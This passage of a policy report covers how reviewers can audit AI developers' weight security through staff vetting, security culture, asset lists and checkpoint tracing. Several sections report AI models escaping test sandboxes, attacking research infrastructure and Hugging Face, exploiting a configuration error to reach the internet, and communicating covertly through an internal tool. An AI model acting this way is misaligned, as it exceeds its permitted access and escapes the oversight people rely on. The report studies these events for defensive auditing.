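Continuing checks also have drawbacks. If an annual screen wrongly flags 5% of honest people each year at random, 23% of them will have been wrongly flagged at least once after five years. In practice, the screen would probably flag the same people repeatedly, for instance because their parents live abroad, which is worse for those people. Staff may also hide a debt or a divorce if they think mentioning it will end their career. A developer that wants people to report problems has to help those who do, and restore their access once the problem is under control.

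### What developers say they do

Anthropic's *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025) lists three background checks the company may run before making a formal offer to someone in the United States: verifying past jobs and qualifications, searching lists of sanctioned people and politicians, and looking for a criminal record. The checks vary by role. The policy also lets Anthropic monitor everything employees create, send or download on its systems, as far as the law permits. The policy doesn't provide for repeating the background checks after someone is hired.

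In 2025 Anthropic announced stricter measures, including planned clearance levels for employees and training on insider risk, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also recruited people from US intelligence agencies to watch for threats among its staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put a former FBI agent in charge of corporate security. OpenAI and Google were already tightening their screening of staff and applicants in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*.

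Hiring experienced people to do the vetting is a good sign, but a reviewer still needs to know which employees they have vetted and what they look for. They may also have little power over their own bosses. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the chip-equipment maker ASML, estimates that 90% of companies completely ignore the risk that an executive will fall prey to a spy (The Straits Times' *Help wanted*). Executives need the same vetting as anyone else with comparable access.

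Constantin reports that before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Anthropic also warned that outsiders could pressure employees to share sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, but the statement about false identities is more informative than most because it describes something that has already happened. It shows that Anthropic has detected some of these applicants, but it doesn't show how many Anthropic missed.

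Database checks are weak against applicants who use stolen identities. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains people to resist hackers, hired a North Korean who was using a stolen American identity. The background check found no problems because the identity belonged to a real person with a clean record. A developer can make this kind of fraud much harder by meeting new staff in person, comparing their faces with their documents and calling former employers on numbers it has found itself.

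### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder concealed in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. The company traced it to one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national. It fired him and contacted the FBI, according to the Associated Press article *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. Agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh with his family on one-way tickets. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

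OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The court case isn't about espionage, and in November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At a hearing the following week, a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one device, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. The judge released him on a $1 million bond. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions (Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*). His trial is due to begin on 20 January.

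Ordinary checks of the accused engineer's past jobs and criminal record would not have revealed any of the conduct that prosecutors allege. A review of his foreign contacts might have revealed more. Prosecutors say he exchanged messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who encouraged him to join a Saudi AI project, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Some of his Saudi connections were public. Antena 3 reports that he hosted a discussion in San Francisco that the Saudi communications minister attended.

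But knowing this wouldn't have justified rejecting him. Many honest engineers know officials in their home countries, and OpenAI was itself meeting the Saudi government. Prosecutors don't allege that the royal told him to plant a device or steal anything, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI case defendant’s contacts with Saudi prince*. OpenAI could reasonably have responded to the contacts by keeping him away from its Saudi negotiations and looking into any unusual interest he showed in them.

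Prosecutors allege that he did show such an interest, repeatedly asking an internal AI tool about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Cameras also recorded him about six times in September near the conference room, which he had no authority to enter. If that account is right, the foreign contacts and the searches were each weak evidence alone, but a developer that connected them would have had good reason to talk to him before anyone found the recorder.

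### Foreign nationals

Coxon proposes mandatory background checks and possibly aerospace-style restrictions on hiring foreigners. The US Commerce Department has already tried something similar. On 12 June 2026, it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including foreign employees inside the United States, access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but it could impose similar ones on another model.

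The best argument for treating some foreign nationals differently is that their governments can pressure them. China, for example, can threaten an engineer's parents and has a law requiring citizens to help its intelligence services. An honest person may give in to such threats, so assessors can learn little about this risk from a clean record and good references.

However, nationality is a very inaccurate screen. Even if one in 100 employees from a rival country were a threat, ten times the rate in the earlier example, a ban would exclude 99 honest people for every threat. It also wouldn't stop Americans who need money, or foreign-born citizens who also have relatives in the rival country.

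Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct instead, with stricter vetting for more sensitive access. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search of sanctions lists. People who work with unreleased models, or test whether a model can help build weapons, would also answer questions about regular travel, business interests and continuing contacts abroad. The few who can move raw weights would be vetted under something like the clearance guidelines, with continuous checks. The export rules for military technology already work partly this way, since they let some companies screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries.

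This approach doesn't solve the problem of export-controlled technology. Showing such technology to a foreign employee, even in California, counts as exporting it to that person's country. The employer then needs a licence for that employee, who must stay away from the work until the licence arrives. For military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so a developer may have to keep them out of certain weapons tests.

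A broad ban on foreign nationals could do serious harm. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A ban would affect fewer than that, since many of them are now citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad. But China is recruiting the researchers it would exclude. Simon (2026) calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm" because it shrinks American research and speeds up China's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* similarly argues that scientists who lose federal grants on security grounds still have their ideas and now have a reason to take them elsewhere.

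The harm a restriction does to the developer depends mainly on how many jobs it covers. Keeping foreign nationals out of a company of 2,000 could help its competitors more than a theft of the weights would. Unusually strict vetting of the 20 people who can copy the weights does little harm, though it means some excellent engineers will do other work. Risk-based vetting is therefore the better policy for almost everyone, and a reviewer should insist on the strictest version only for that small group.

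### What the law allows

A developer that decided on its own to hire only Americans would probably break the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by national origin. A separate immigration law bars most employers from preferring citizens over refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. Both have exceptions for requirements that the government imposes, but a company's general worry about spies doesn't qualify. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had refused to hire refugees and people with asylum. SpaceX had cited export rules as the reason. The department dropped the case in 2025.

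Developers can lawfully vet people by role if everyone in the same role answers the same questions, but the results may still be very uneven. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 employees in the earlier example are foreign nationals, and 80 of the 100 false flags fall on them because the screen counts family abroad as a risk. One in five honest foreign employees would face an investigation, compared with about one in 80 of the others. The developer should look for questions that flag the two groups more evenly, and any restriction should depend on what the investigation finds.

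Credit-reporting law limits how secretly a developer can vet people. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer needs a person's written permission before it orders a report from a background-check company, and must give the person a copy before rejecting them because of it. California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, adds its own rules on disclosing what an investigation will cover. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it is about.

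Lyons is right that a real spy could learn a lot from such a report. But in the base-rate example, about 98% of the people who received one would be innocent, and many would need it to correct a mistake. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. A June 2026 presidential memorandum already lists vetting help among the ways agencies can assist AI companies. If the company receives only a recommendation, the employee should be able to appeal to an official who can see the whole file, since nobody at the company could correct an error.

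### What a reviewer can check without personal files

A reviewer can assess the vetting without seeing personal details such as debts or relatives abroad. The developer can replace names with numbers and list the date and type of each person's last check beside the access they have. The reviewer then compares this with the list of accounts that can reach the weights. If 80 people can reach them and only 60 have had the check that the developer's policy requires, the vetting is incomplete, however thorough it is for the 60. The other 20 may well be contractors, data centre technicians or senior executives.

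The reviewer can also ask how many people the screen flagged last year, how many lost access, how long each investigation took and how many appeals succeeded. A developer that dismissed everybody it flagged has almost certainly punished innocent people, and its staff will learn not to report anything.

Totals can hide careless work, so someone should read a sample of the files. An examiner bound by confidentiality could read 20 chosen at random and tell the reviewer only how many were incomplete. If one file in ten has a serious gap, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one.

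The most direct test is for someone to apply for a job under an invented identity, with permission from the developer's lawyers and one or two executives, as GAO's investigators applied for licences using invented companies. If the tester gets an offer, the reviewer should find out which checks the developer skipped and who else it hired without them.

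## Signs of a developer's security culture

Security culture is what staff and managers do when a rule slows them down and nobody is checking. A stricter vetting policy does little to keep out applicants with fake identities if recruiters skip checks when they're in a hurry. Culture matters to a reviewer because a training run can last for months and the reviewer will be absent for most of it. When machines fail at night or deadlines approach, staff will have to choose between following a rule and getting round it.

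### The nuclear industry's model

Nuclear facilities also have the problem of assessing security culture. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2017 guide, *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*, borrows a model that the industry used in the 1990s to improve safety after the Chernobyl accident.

In the model, culture has layers. The deepest layer consists of beliefs, mainly that a credible threat exists and that security is important. Above it are the principles that guide people's decisions. The top layer, which outsiders can see, consists of management systems, leaders' behaviour and staff behaviour. The IAEA divides this top layer into 30 characteristics, such as clear responsibilities, regular drills and whether staff follow procedures.

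An assessor has to infer people's beliefs about security from their behaviour. For example, if a developer requires staff to log in with a hardware key but exempts its executives, the assessor might infer that the executives don't expect anyone to attack them.

In a self-assessment, a team from several departments usually starts with an anonymous survey. Surveys reach many people cheaply, but staff may misread the questions or tire of them. The team then interviews some staff to find out why people answered as they did, which works only if they trust the team to keep their answers confidential. It also reviews documents, which can reveal recurring breaches, and watches people at work. Observation is the most direct method, but people behave differently when someone is watching. The team rates what it finds as green, yellow or red, because the IAEA thinks precise scores could mislead.

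In one of the IAEA's worked examples, staff disagree about whether their organisation clearly values security. The assessors first suspect a split between security staff and everyone else, but further interviews rule that out. They conclude that senior managers are setting a bad example and that messages about security aren't getting through. A survey alone would have revealed the disagreement but not its cause.

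The IAEA designed this method for organisations that want to improve, and it warns that staff who assess their own employer are likely to be biased. The bias will probably be worse if a bad result could delay a training run. An outside reviewer can use the same method, but should rely mainly on records that existed before the review was announced. The IAEA similarly finds that earlier observations are often more reliable than those made during a well-publicised assessment.

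### Six indicators for an AI developer

A reviewer could collect six indicators from such records. The IAEA wants indicators that nobody can manipulate, but a determined developer could manipulate all six, so each needs a check.

| Indicator | What it shows | How a developer could game it | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open exceptions to policy, and their age | Whether temporary shortcuts ever end | Rewrite the policy to allow the shortcut, or renew the exception to reset its age | Compare the list with the live settings, and find the date each shortcut began |
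| Time to fix serious findings | Whether security work gets done when it competes with product work | Downgrade findings, or count only those already fixed | Include open findings and use the severity first given |
| Reports of mistakes by staff | Whether people expect fair treatment when they admit an error | Set a quota and collect trivial reports | Ask what share of serious incidents staff reported before monitoring caught them |
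| Whether the security chief has ever stopped a project | Whether the chief has real authority | Stop something unimportant | Ask what the stop cost and who objected |
| Security staffing | How much the company will spend on security | Move engineers across just before the review, or change their titles | Ask how many are still doing security work six months later |
| Treatment of people who raise concerns | Whether bad news reaches managers | Sideline critics instead of firing them, or pay them to keep quiet | Trace the pay, promotions and departures of everyone who raised a serious concern |

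A developer's average repair time can be misleading if it leaves out findings that are still open. Suppose a developer has ten serious findings, fixes eight of them in ten days each, and leaves two open for 200 days. It can truthfully report an average repair time of ten days. If the reviewer counts the open findings at their current age, the average is 48 days. The two open findings are probably also the hardest or least convenient to fix.

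A low number of reported mistakes can also be a bad sign. Suppose one developer knows of 50 incidents, 40 of which staff reported themselves, while another knows of 10, only one of which staff reported. Staff at the second developer seem to hide mistakes, so there are probably more that nobody has found.

A security chief who has never stopped a project may have worked with teams early enough that none needed stopping. The reviewer should ask when the chief came closest to stopping one, and whether the project changed as a result. A pause after a public disaster is weaker evidence of the chief's authority, because by then almost everyone in the company may want one.

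### Thin evidence that culture predicts breaches

The evidence that these indicators predict breaches is thin. The IAEA blames most security lapses on human failings, and most of those on a defective organisational culture, but gives no data to support either claim. There is better evidence on workplace accidents, where studies generally find fewer injuries when staff think their employer takes safety seriously, although this is partly because staff think worse of their employer after an accident. These results also may not carry over to security, where thieves deliberately look for weaknesses.

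There are too few frontier developers to show statistically whether those with a better security culture have fewer breaches. Suppose five developers with a good culture each have a 5% chance per year of a serious breach that becomes public, and five with a bad culture each have a 10% chance. After five years, there would be about a one-in-three chance that the good group had had at least as many of these breaches as the bad group.

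Stories of ignored warnings are weak evidence too, because journalists usually look for them after something has gone wrong and rarely report the ignored warnings that had no consequences. A reviewer should therefore use the indicators to decide where to investigate further, and shouldn't approve or refuse a run because of them alone. Some indicators are still worth acting on directly. If a temporary exception lets 40 extra people copy checkpoints, the developer should end the exception whether or not old exceptions predict breaches in general.

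### Staff warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI has the most detailed public record of staff warnings, partly because former employees and journalists have focused on it so much. In November 2026, Reuters reported that staff had been raising concerns about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. According to NDTV, five people told Reuters that employees had taken these concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

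OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". That reasonably defends how OpenAI responds to incidents, but the employees had complained that managers didn't act on earlier warnings.

The employees are anonymous, and any company of this size has people who want more spent on security. Managers can also be right to reject a warning. A reviewer could ask OpenAI for the most serious warnings since 2022, the names of the people who decided how to respond to each, and the reasons they wrote down at the time. If there are no written reasons, the employees' account becomes more believable.

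*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article republished by DT Next, describes emails in which two employees told executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say no extra protections followed. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The warnings concerned the models' behaviour rather than theft of their weights, but decisions about weight security involve the same kind of choice between a deadline and a precaution.

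OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes security reports seriously and had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers found. Some of those researchers say the company disregarded them at first. In NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned Of Security Gaps, Company Ignored Them*, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation says his September report of a flaw reached the right team only after he contacted people he knew at OpenAI. The company later fixed the flaw and paid $500 for it. The dates of the emails and repairs would show which account is more accurate.

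OpenAI has since raised its rewards for reporting security flaws. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid $6,500 to the Hacktron researchers who got into its code repository, but in November announced rewards of up to $172,000 for exceptional findings. It also planned another internal "security sprint". Larger rewards should bring in more reports, but they don't speed up fixes.

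One person told Reuters that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on its security infrastructure in August. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety and security projects at about the same time. Both moves took staff away from other work, which makes them better evidence of a security culture than a statement of values. They also suggest that neither company had been doing enough. Engineers who are new to security may take months to become useful, so the reviewer should ask how many will stay until the run ends.

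### Aschenbrenner's memo

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year, after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI's internal messages, he shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI fired him in April 2024.

*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that Aschenbrenner said on a podcast that OpenAI had fired him after he raised his concerns with the board. The company had accused him of a leak. He says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

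OpenAI denies punishing him for the warning. Its spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, said the company appreciated his concerns and that they hadn't led to his departure, according to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024). She added that OpenAI disagreed with claims he had since made about its work.

Both accounts could be partly right. Aschenbrenner may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in a less troublesome employee. The best test is how OpenAI treated people who shared similar documents but hadn't criticised its security. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the company fired a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time over alleged leaks. His firing would support OpenAI's account if he had shared something comparable and made no similar complaints, but neither is clear from the report.

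### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 1 October 2026 is harder to judge, because a reviewer wants a developer to keep its secrets but also wants its staff to speak openly to outside evaluators.

In September, OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of Astra. Its security team asked Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones. According to Mint, the team found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three.

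OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described publicly, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

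The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending it. Korbak was on the team that worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, so talking to outsiders was part of his job. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential.

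There is a good case that the dismissals were ordinary enforcement. Model designs are short enough to leak in a conversation, and disappearing messages destroy the records an investigator would need. OpenAI also investigated more thoroughly than Google, which at first took Ding's word that he had deleted its files. Exempting well-known safety researchers from confidentiality rules would repeat the mistake of exempting executives from hardware keys.

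But the dismissals could also discourage outside scrutiny. If staff don't know which conversations are allowed, their safest choice is to avoid evaluators altogether. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that all three had posted publicly about the dangers of AI in the weeks before they were fired. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is plausible because they limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone.

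Wang's account is the most directly relevant to security culture. She says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, but it hadn't, and that she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself. If Wang is right, OpenAI left an unnecessary permission open for almost a year and then fired someone who had reported her own mistake. A reviewer could check much of this from the dates of her request and her report.

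OpenAI may have fired three safety researchers for good reasons that it can't publish, but employees who don't know those reasons may still become afraid to talk. The researchers asked OpenAI in an open letter to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* calls those rules a key early test. OpenAI told staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, so it has little reason to delay issuing the rules.

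On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman for a broader commitment not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. An unlimited promise would go too far, because an employee could label almost any model design as safety information and send it to anyone. A promise that covered disclosures to named evaluators, regulators and the board would protect people who raise concerns without excusing leaks to competitors.

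A reviewer judging the dismissals could ask an independent lawyer to read the investigation file in confidence. The lawyer would report which written rules the three had broken, whether OpenAI had explained those rules beforehand, and how it had treated others who broke them. If OpenAI refuses, the reviewer should put less trust in reassuring interviews with its staff. Interviewers should choose people at random and speak to enough of them that managers can't work out who said what.

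## How documented security differs from actual security

Staff who speak openly to a reviewer can still give wrong answers, because they describe the systems as they believe them to be. A security plan can likewise be accurate when a manager signs it and wrong six months later, even if no one lied.

### How the gap opens

A security certificate covers only the systems within its scope. If a certified developer moves its checkpoints to a new cluster outside that scope, it can still truthfully call itself certified, and a reviewer may wrongly assume that the certificate covers the cluster.

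Exceptions to the security policy pile up because closing one is never as urgent as granting it. A developer that grants four temporary exceptions a month and forgets to close one in five will have about 19 permanent ones after two years, even though its written policy hasn't changed.

Settings also change over time. A developer that makes 50 changes a day to its software and permissions makes about 18,000 a year. If one change in 5,000 accidentally opens a route to the weights, that is three or four new routes a year. Looking for such mistakes helps but doesn't find them all. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) described how OpenAI used AI models to search its systems for configuration errors, excessive permissions and unintended connections. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error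 to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Research tools often go unreviewed because they start as experiments. An engineer who writes a short program to copy checkpoints between two clusters may not think to show it to the security team, and a year later 30 colleagues may depend on it.

Other companies' systems are easy to overlook too. A developer's policy binds its own staff, but a cloud company may run its machines and a software supplier may hold its payroll data. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* reports on Lava Labs' list of the ten main security risks in AI data centres, which includes "certification gaps and provider transparency failures". Lava Labs also warns that data centres now reassign machines between unrelated customers, so a reviewer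 should ask who previously used the developer's machines and what the cloud company did to them before reassigning them.

Finally, people describe plans as if they had carried them out. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* described strategies for its new data centres that "include implementing advanced access controls". That could mean the controls were working, engineers were installing them, or OpenAI planned to install them.

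The word "fixed" can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a security sprint in which more than 250 people looked for flaws across the company. Follow-up checks found that some repairs engineers had merged into the code were not running on OpenAI's machines. An engineer could have honestly reported such a flaw as fixed after the merge, but an attacker could still have used it.

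### Published claims beside events

OpenAI has published more about how it protects weights than most developers have. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists several measures for unreleased weights, including requiring more than one person to approve access and restricting outgoing traffic. These are the right kinds of control, but a reviewer can't tell how long a theft would take without knowing how much outgoing traffic is allowed.

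In July 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had adopted a "deny-by-default" approach to internet connections and had physically isolated portions of its infrastructure. A year later, OpenAI's AI agents reached the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. These accounts can both be true, because a default can have exceptions and SiliconANGLE described only portions of the infrastructure as isolated. A reviewer who read the 2025 description should have asked for a list of the isolated systems and of every exception to the default.

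OpenAI's newer claims are easier to check. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now takes place with no live internet access, behind network barriers that cut off the entire cluster. A reviewer could pick a few machines in the cluster and have someone try to contact an outside server from each.

### Three intrusions and the test escapes

In 2023, an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, NDTV reports. OpenAI said the intruder reached only Slack channels (workplace group chats) that were open to the whole company. Neither NDTV nor OpenAI suggested that the intruder reached model weights. But if both accounts are right, details of OpenAI's most advanced model were in channels that every employee could read. A reviewer would have learned of the intrusion from the internal incident report, but the public didn't know about it until the New York Times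 revealed it in July 2024.

The Hacktron break-in of July 2026 began outside OpenAI's own systems. *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), by three Hacktron researchers who write as rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, describes how they first took control of OpenAI's public help forum, which the company Discourse hosts. From there they got into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and then into OpenAI's internal code. They proposed one harmless code change to prove their access, then stopped. The effort took less than 72 hours and, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), cost less than $3,000 in AI use.

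OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the researchers' first report, and says the shared code repository doesn't contain weights. It also pointed out that its bug bounty, the programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, explicitly excluded testing of the forum. A reviewer could have seen a warning sign in that exclusion. OpenAI may have had good reasons for it, since the forum ran on another company's machines, but people signed in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. A reviewer has reason to ask about any excluded system that accepts the developer's own logins.

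Cathedral Systems, a new American security company, got into Anthropic in October 2026 through business software from outside suppliers. Its researchers tried for a few days and failed, then AI agents found a way in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, including some about Anthropic's most advanced models.

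Anthropic confirmed that intruders had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said nobody had reached source code or weights. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access the same day. Infobae fairly objects that the intruders still had time to read salaries and transcripts.

Both companies have an interest in how the incident is described, since Cathedral sells security to the government and to businesses, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and failed to disclose everything it had done, while Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post. He considered them significant and thought Anthropic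 could have done much better. A reviewer would have learned of the risk from a register of outside software showing which internal systems each product could reach, but not from Anthropic's policy on dangerous models.

In the test escapes disclosed in the summer of 2026, the intruders were AI models rather than people. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could really do. The models got out of their test environment, broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the models exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and acted against the goals of their tasks. The New York Times reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models escaped from tests and attacked other systems.

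There is no public evidence that OpenAI's agents took any weights, but this case probably came closest to them, because developers train their models on research infrastructure. Earlier, in May, agents had used a shared internal tool in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they had compromised the same tool and caused an outage. A reviewer who saw records of those events would have had good reason to doubt that the test environment was isolated.

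### What ratings of safety frameworks measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

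Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best commitments of all 12 would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by copying their competitors. Protection against theft is only one part of one of the four areas, so the overall score is a poor measure of weight security, even as documented.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that documents may not reflect practice. Suppose two developers publish identical frameworks, but only one enforces a rule that two people must approve every copy of a checkpoint. Both would get the same score. Either could also raise its score to 54% just by copying its competitors' best commitments into its framework, without changing any security settings.

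A developer with excellent security will still score badly if it publishes little about it. Anthropic's weights aren't necessarily four times as safe as Cohere's just because its score is about four times as high. The defence contractors who scored themselves also show that practice can fall far short of a signed commitment.

The ratings still help a reviewer choose questions. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, so a reviewer of one of those seven should ask whether anyone inside the company checks the controls. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" when describing major decisions, including whether to pause development. A reviewer could ask who would decide, and what that person would have done in a specific past case.

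### How to find the gaps

A reviewer can find many of these gaps by comparing what the developer has written down with what its systems are doing. Five checks cover most of the causes:

| Check | What it would probably have caught | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the asset list with a network scan | OpenAI's forum and the business software at Anthropic, if the reviewer included outside services | Messages open to all staff; unknown flaws in listed software |
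| Export the live access rules | GPT-4 details in company-wide channels; ChatGPT accounts that could open internal code | Flaws that let an intruder get around the rules |
| Trace every copy of a random checkpoint | Possibly a link between stored weights and the test environment | The 2023, Hacktron and Cathedral intrusions |
| Read the exceptions register | The safeguards switched off for OpenAI's tests; the forum's exclusion from outside testing | Shortcuts that nobody recorded |
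| Ask for the last three incident reports | The 2023 intrusion, if asked soon afterwards; the trouble with test agents in May and early July 2026 | A weakness that nobody had yet used |

An asset list should name every machine and service the developer uses. A network scan contacts every address on the network and records which ones respond. Suppose the list has 900 systems and the scan finds 800, of which 720 are on the list. The other 80 are missing from the list. The scan found only 80% of the listed systems, so if it also found 80% of the unlisted ones, there are 20 more that neither the list nor the scan includes. The true number is probably higher, because a system that someone forgot to list is also more likely to be somewhere the scan can't reach.

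A scan of the developer's own network won't find a forum or sales program that runs elsewhere, so the reviewer should also get a list of every outside service that accepts the company's logins or connects to its data. Even a large developer may not have a complete list ready. OpenAI began its security sprint by mapping its own systems with the help of AI, and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, before the map was complete.

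The reviewer should watch someone export the access rules from the live system, then compare the export with the approved list. A 2026 episode shows how far a list can differ from actual access, though it concerned permission to use a model rather than to copy its weights. Anthropic gave the White House a list of 111 organisations due to get early access to its Mythos model. It later disclosed that roughly 50 more already had access, according to officials quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust — and then its flagship product*. The officials said Anthropic took days to name the additional recipients. A person close to the company denied that it had withheld the name of a partner.

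**Checkpoint tracing.** The reviewer picks a checkpoint from the training records, not from the storage list, because a forgotten copy won't be on the storage list. The choice should be random and the developer should learn of it only on the day, so that nobody has time to tidy up. The tracing then has four steps:

1. Compute the file's cryptographic fingerprint, which is the same for every exact copy.
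2. Search for that fingerprint in all storage, including backups, test clusters and rented machines.
3. For each copy, find the log entry that records who made it, why, and who approved it.
4. For each copy that the log records as deleted, check that it has gone.

A checkpoint's fingerprint changes if someone splits the file or stores the weights at lower precision, so the reviewer should also list every program that read the checkpoint and find out what each one wrote afterwards. If one checkpoint in 20 has an unrecorded copy, the reviewer would need to trace 45 checkpoints to have a 90% chance of finding one with such a copy. Staff can't trace that many by hand before every run, so the developer should automate the search and the reviewer should repeat a few traces manually.

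A register of security exceptions should list each exception's reason, owner, start date and end date. The reviewer should start with those that affect the weights and check a few against the live settings. An empty register suggests that people take shortcuts without asking. OpenAI's decision to switch off safeguards during tests was a defensible exception, since the safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. But it made security depend more on the isolation of the test environment, and somebody should have checked that isolation again before approving the exception.

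The reviewer should take the three most recent incidents from the ticket system, because a developer that chooses which incidents to share may offer its three mildest. Outages and near misses count as incidents, since one of the warnings before the Hugging Face attack appeared as an outage. For each incident, the reviewer should ask for evidence that the fix is running on the machines, not just that an engineer has merged it.

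### Do the break-ins show that the system works?

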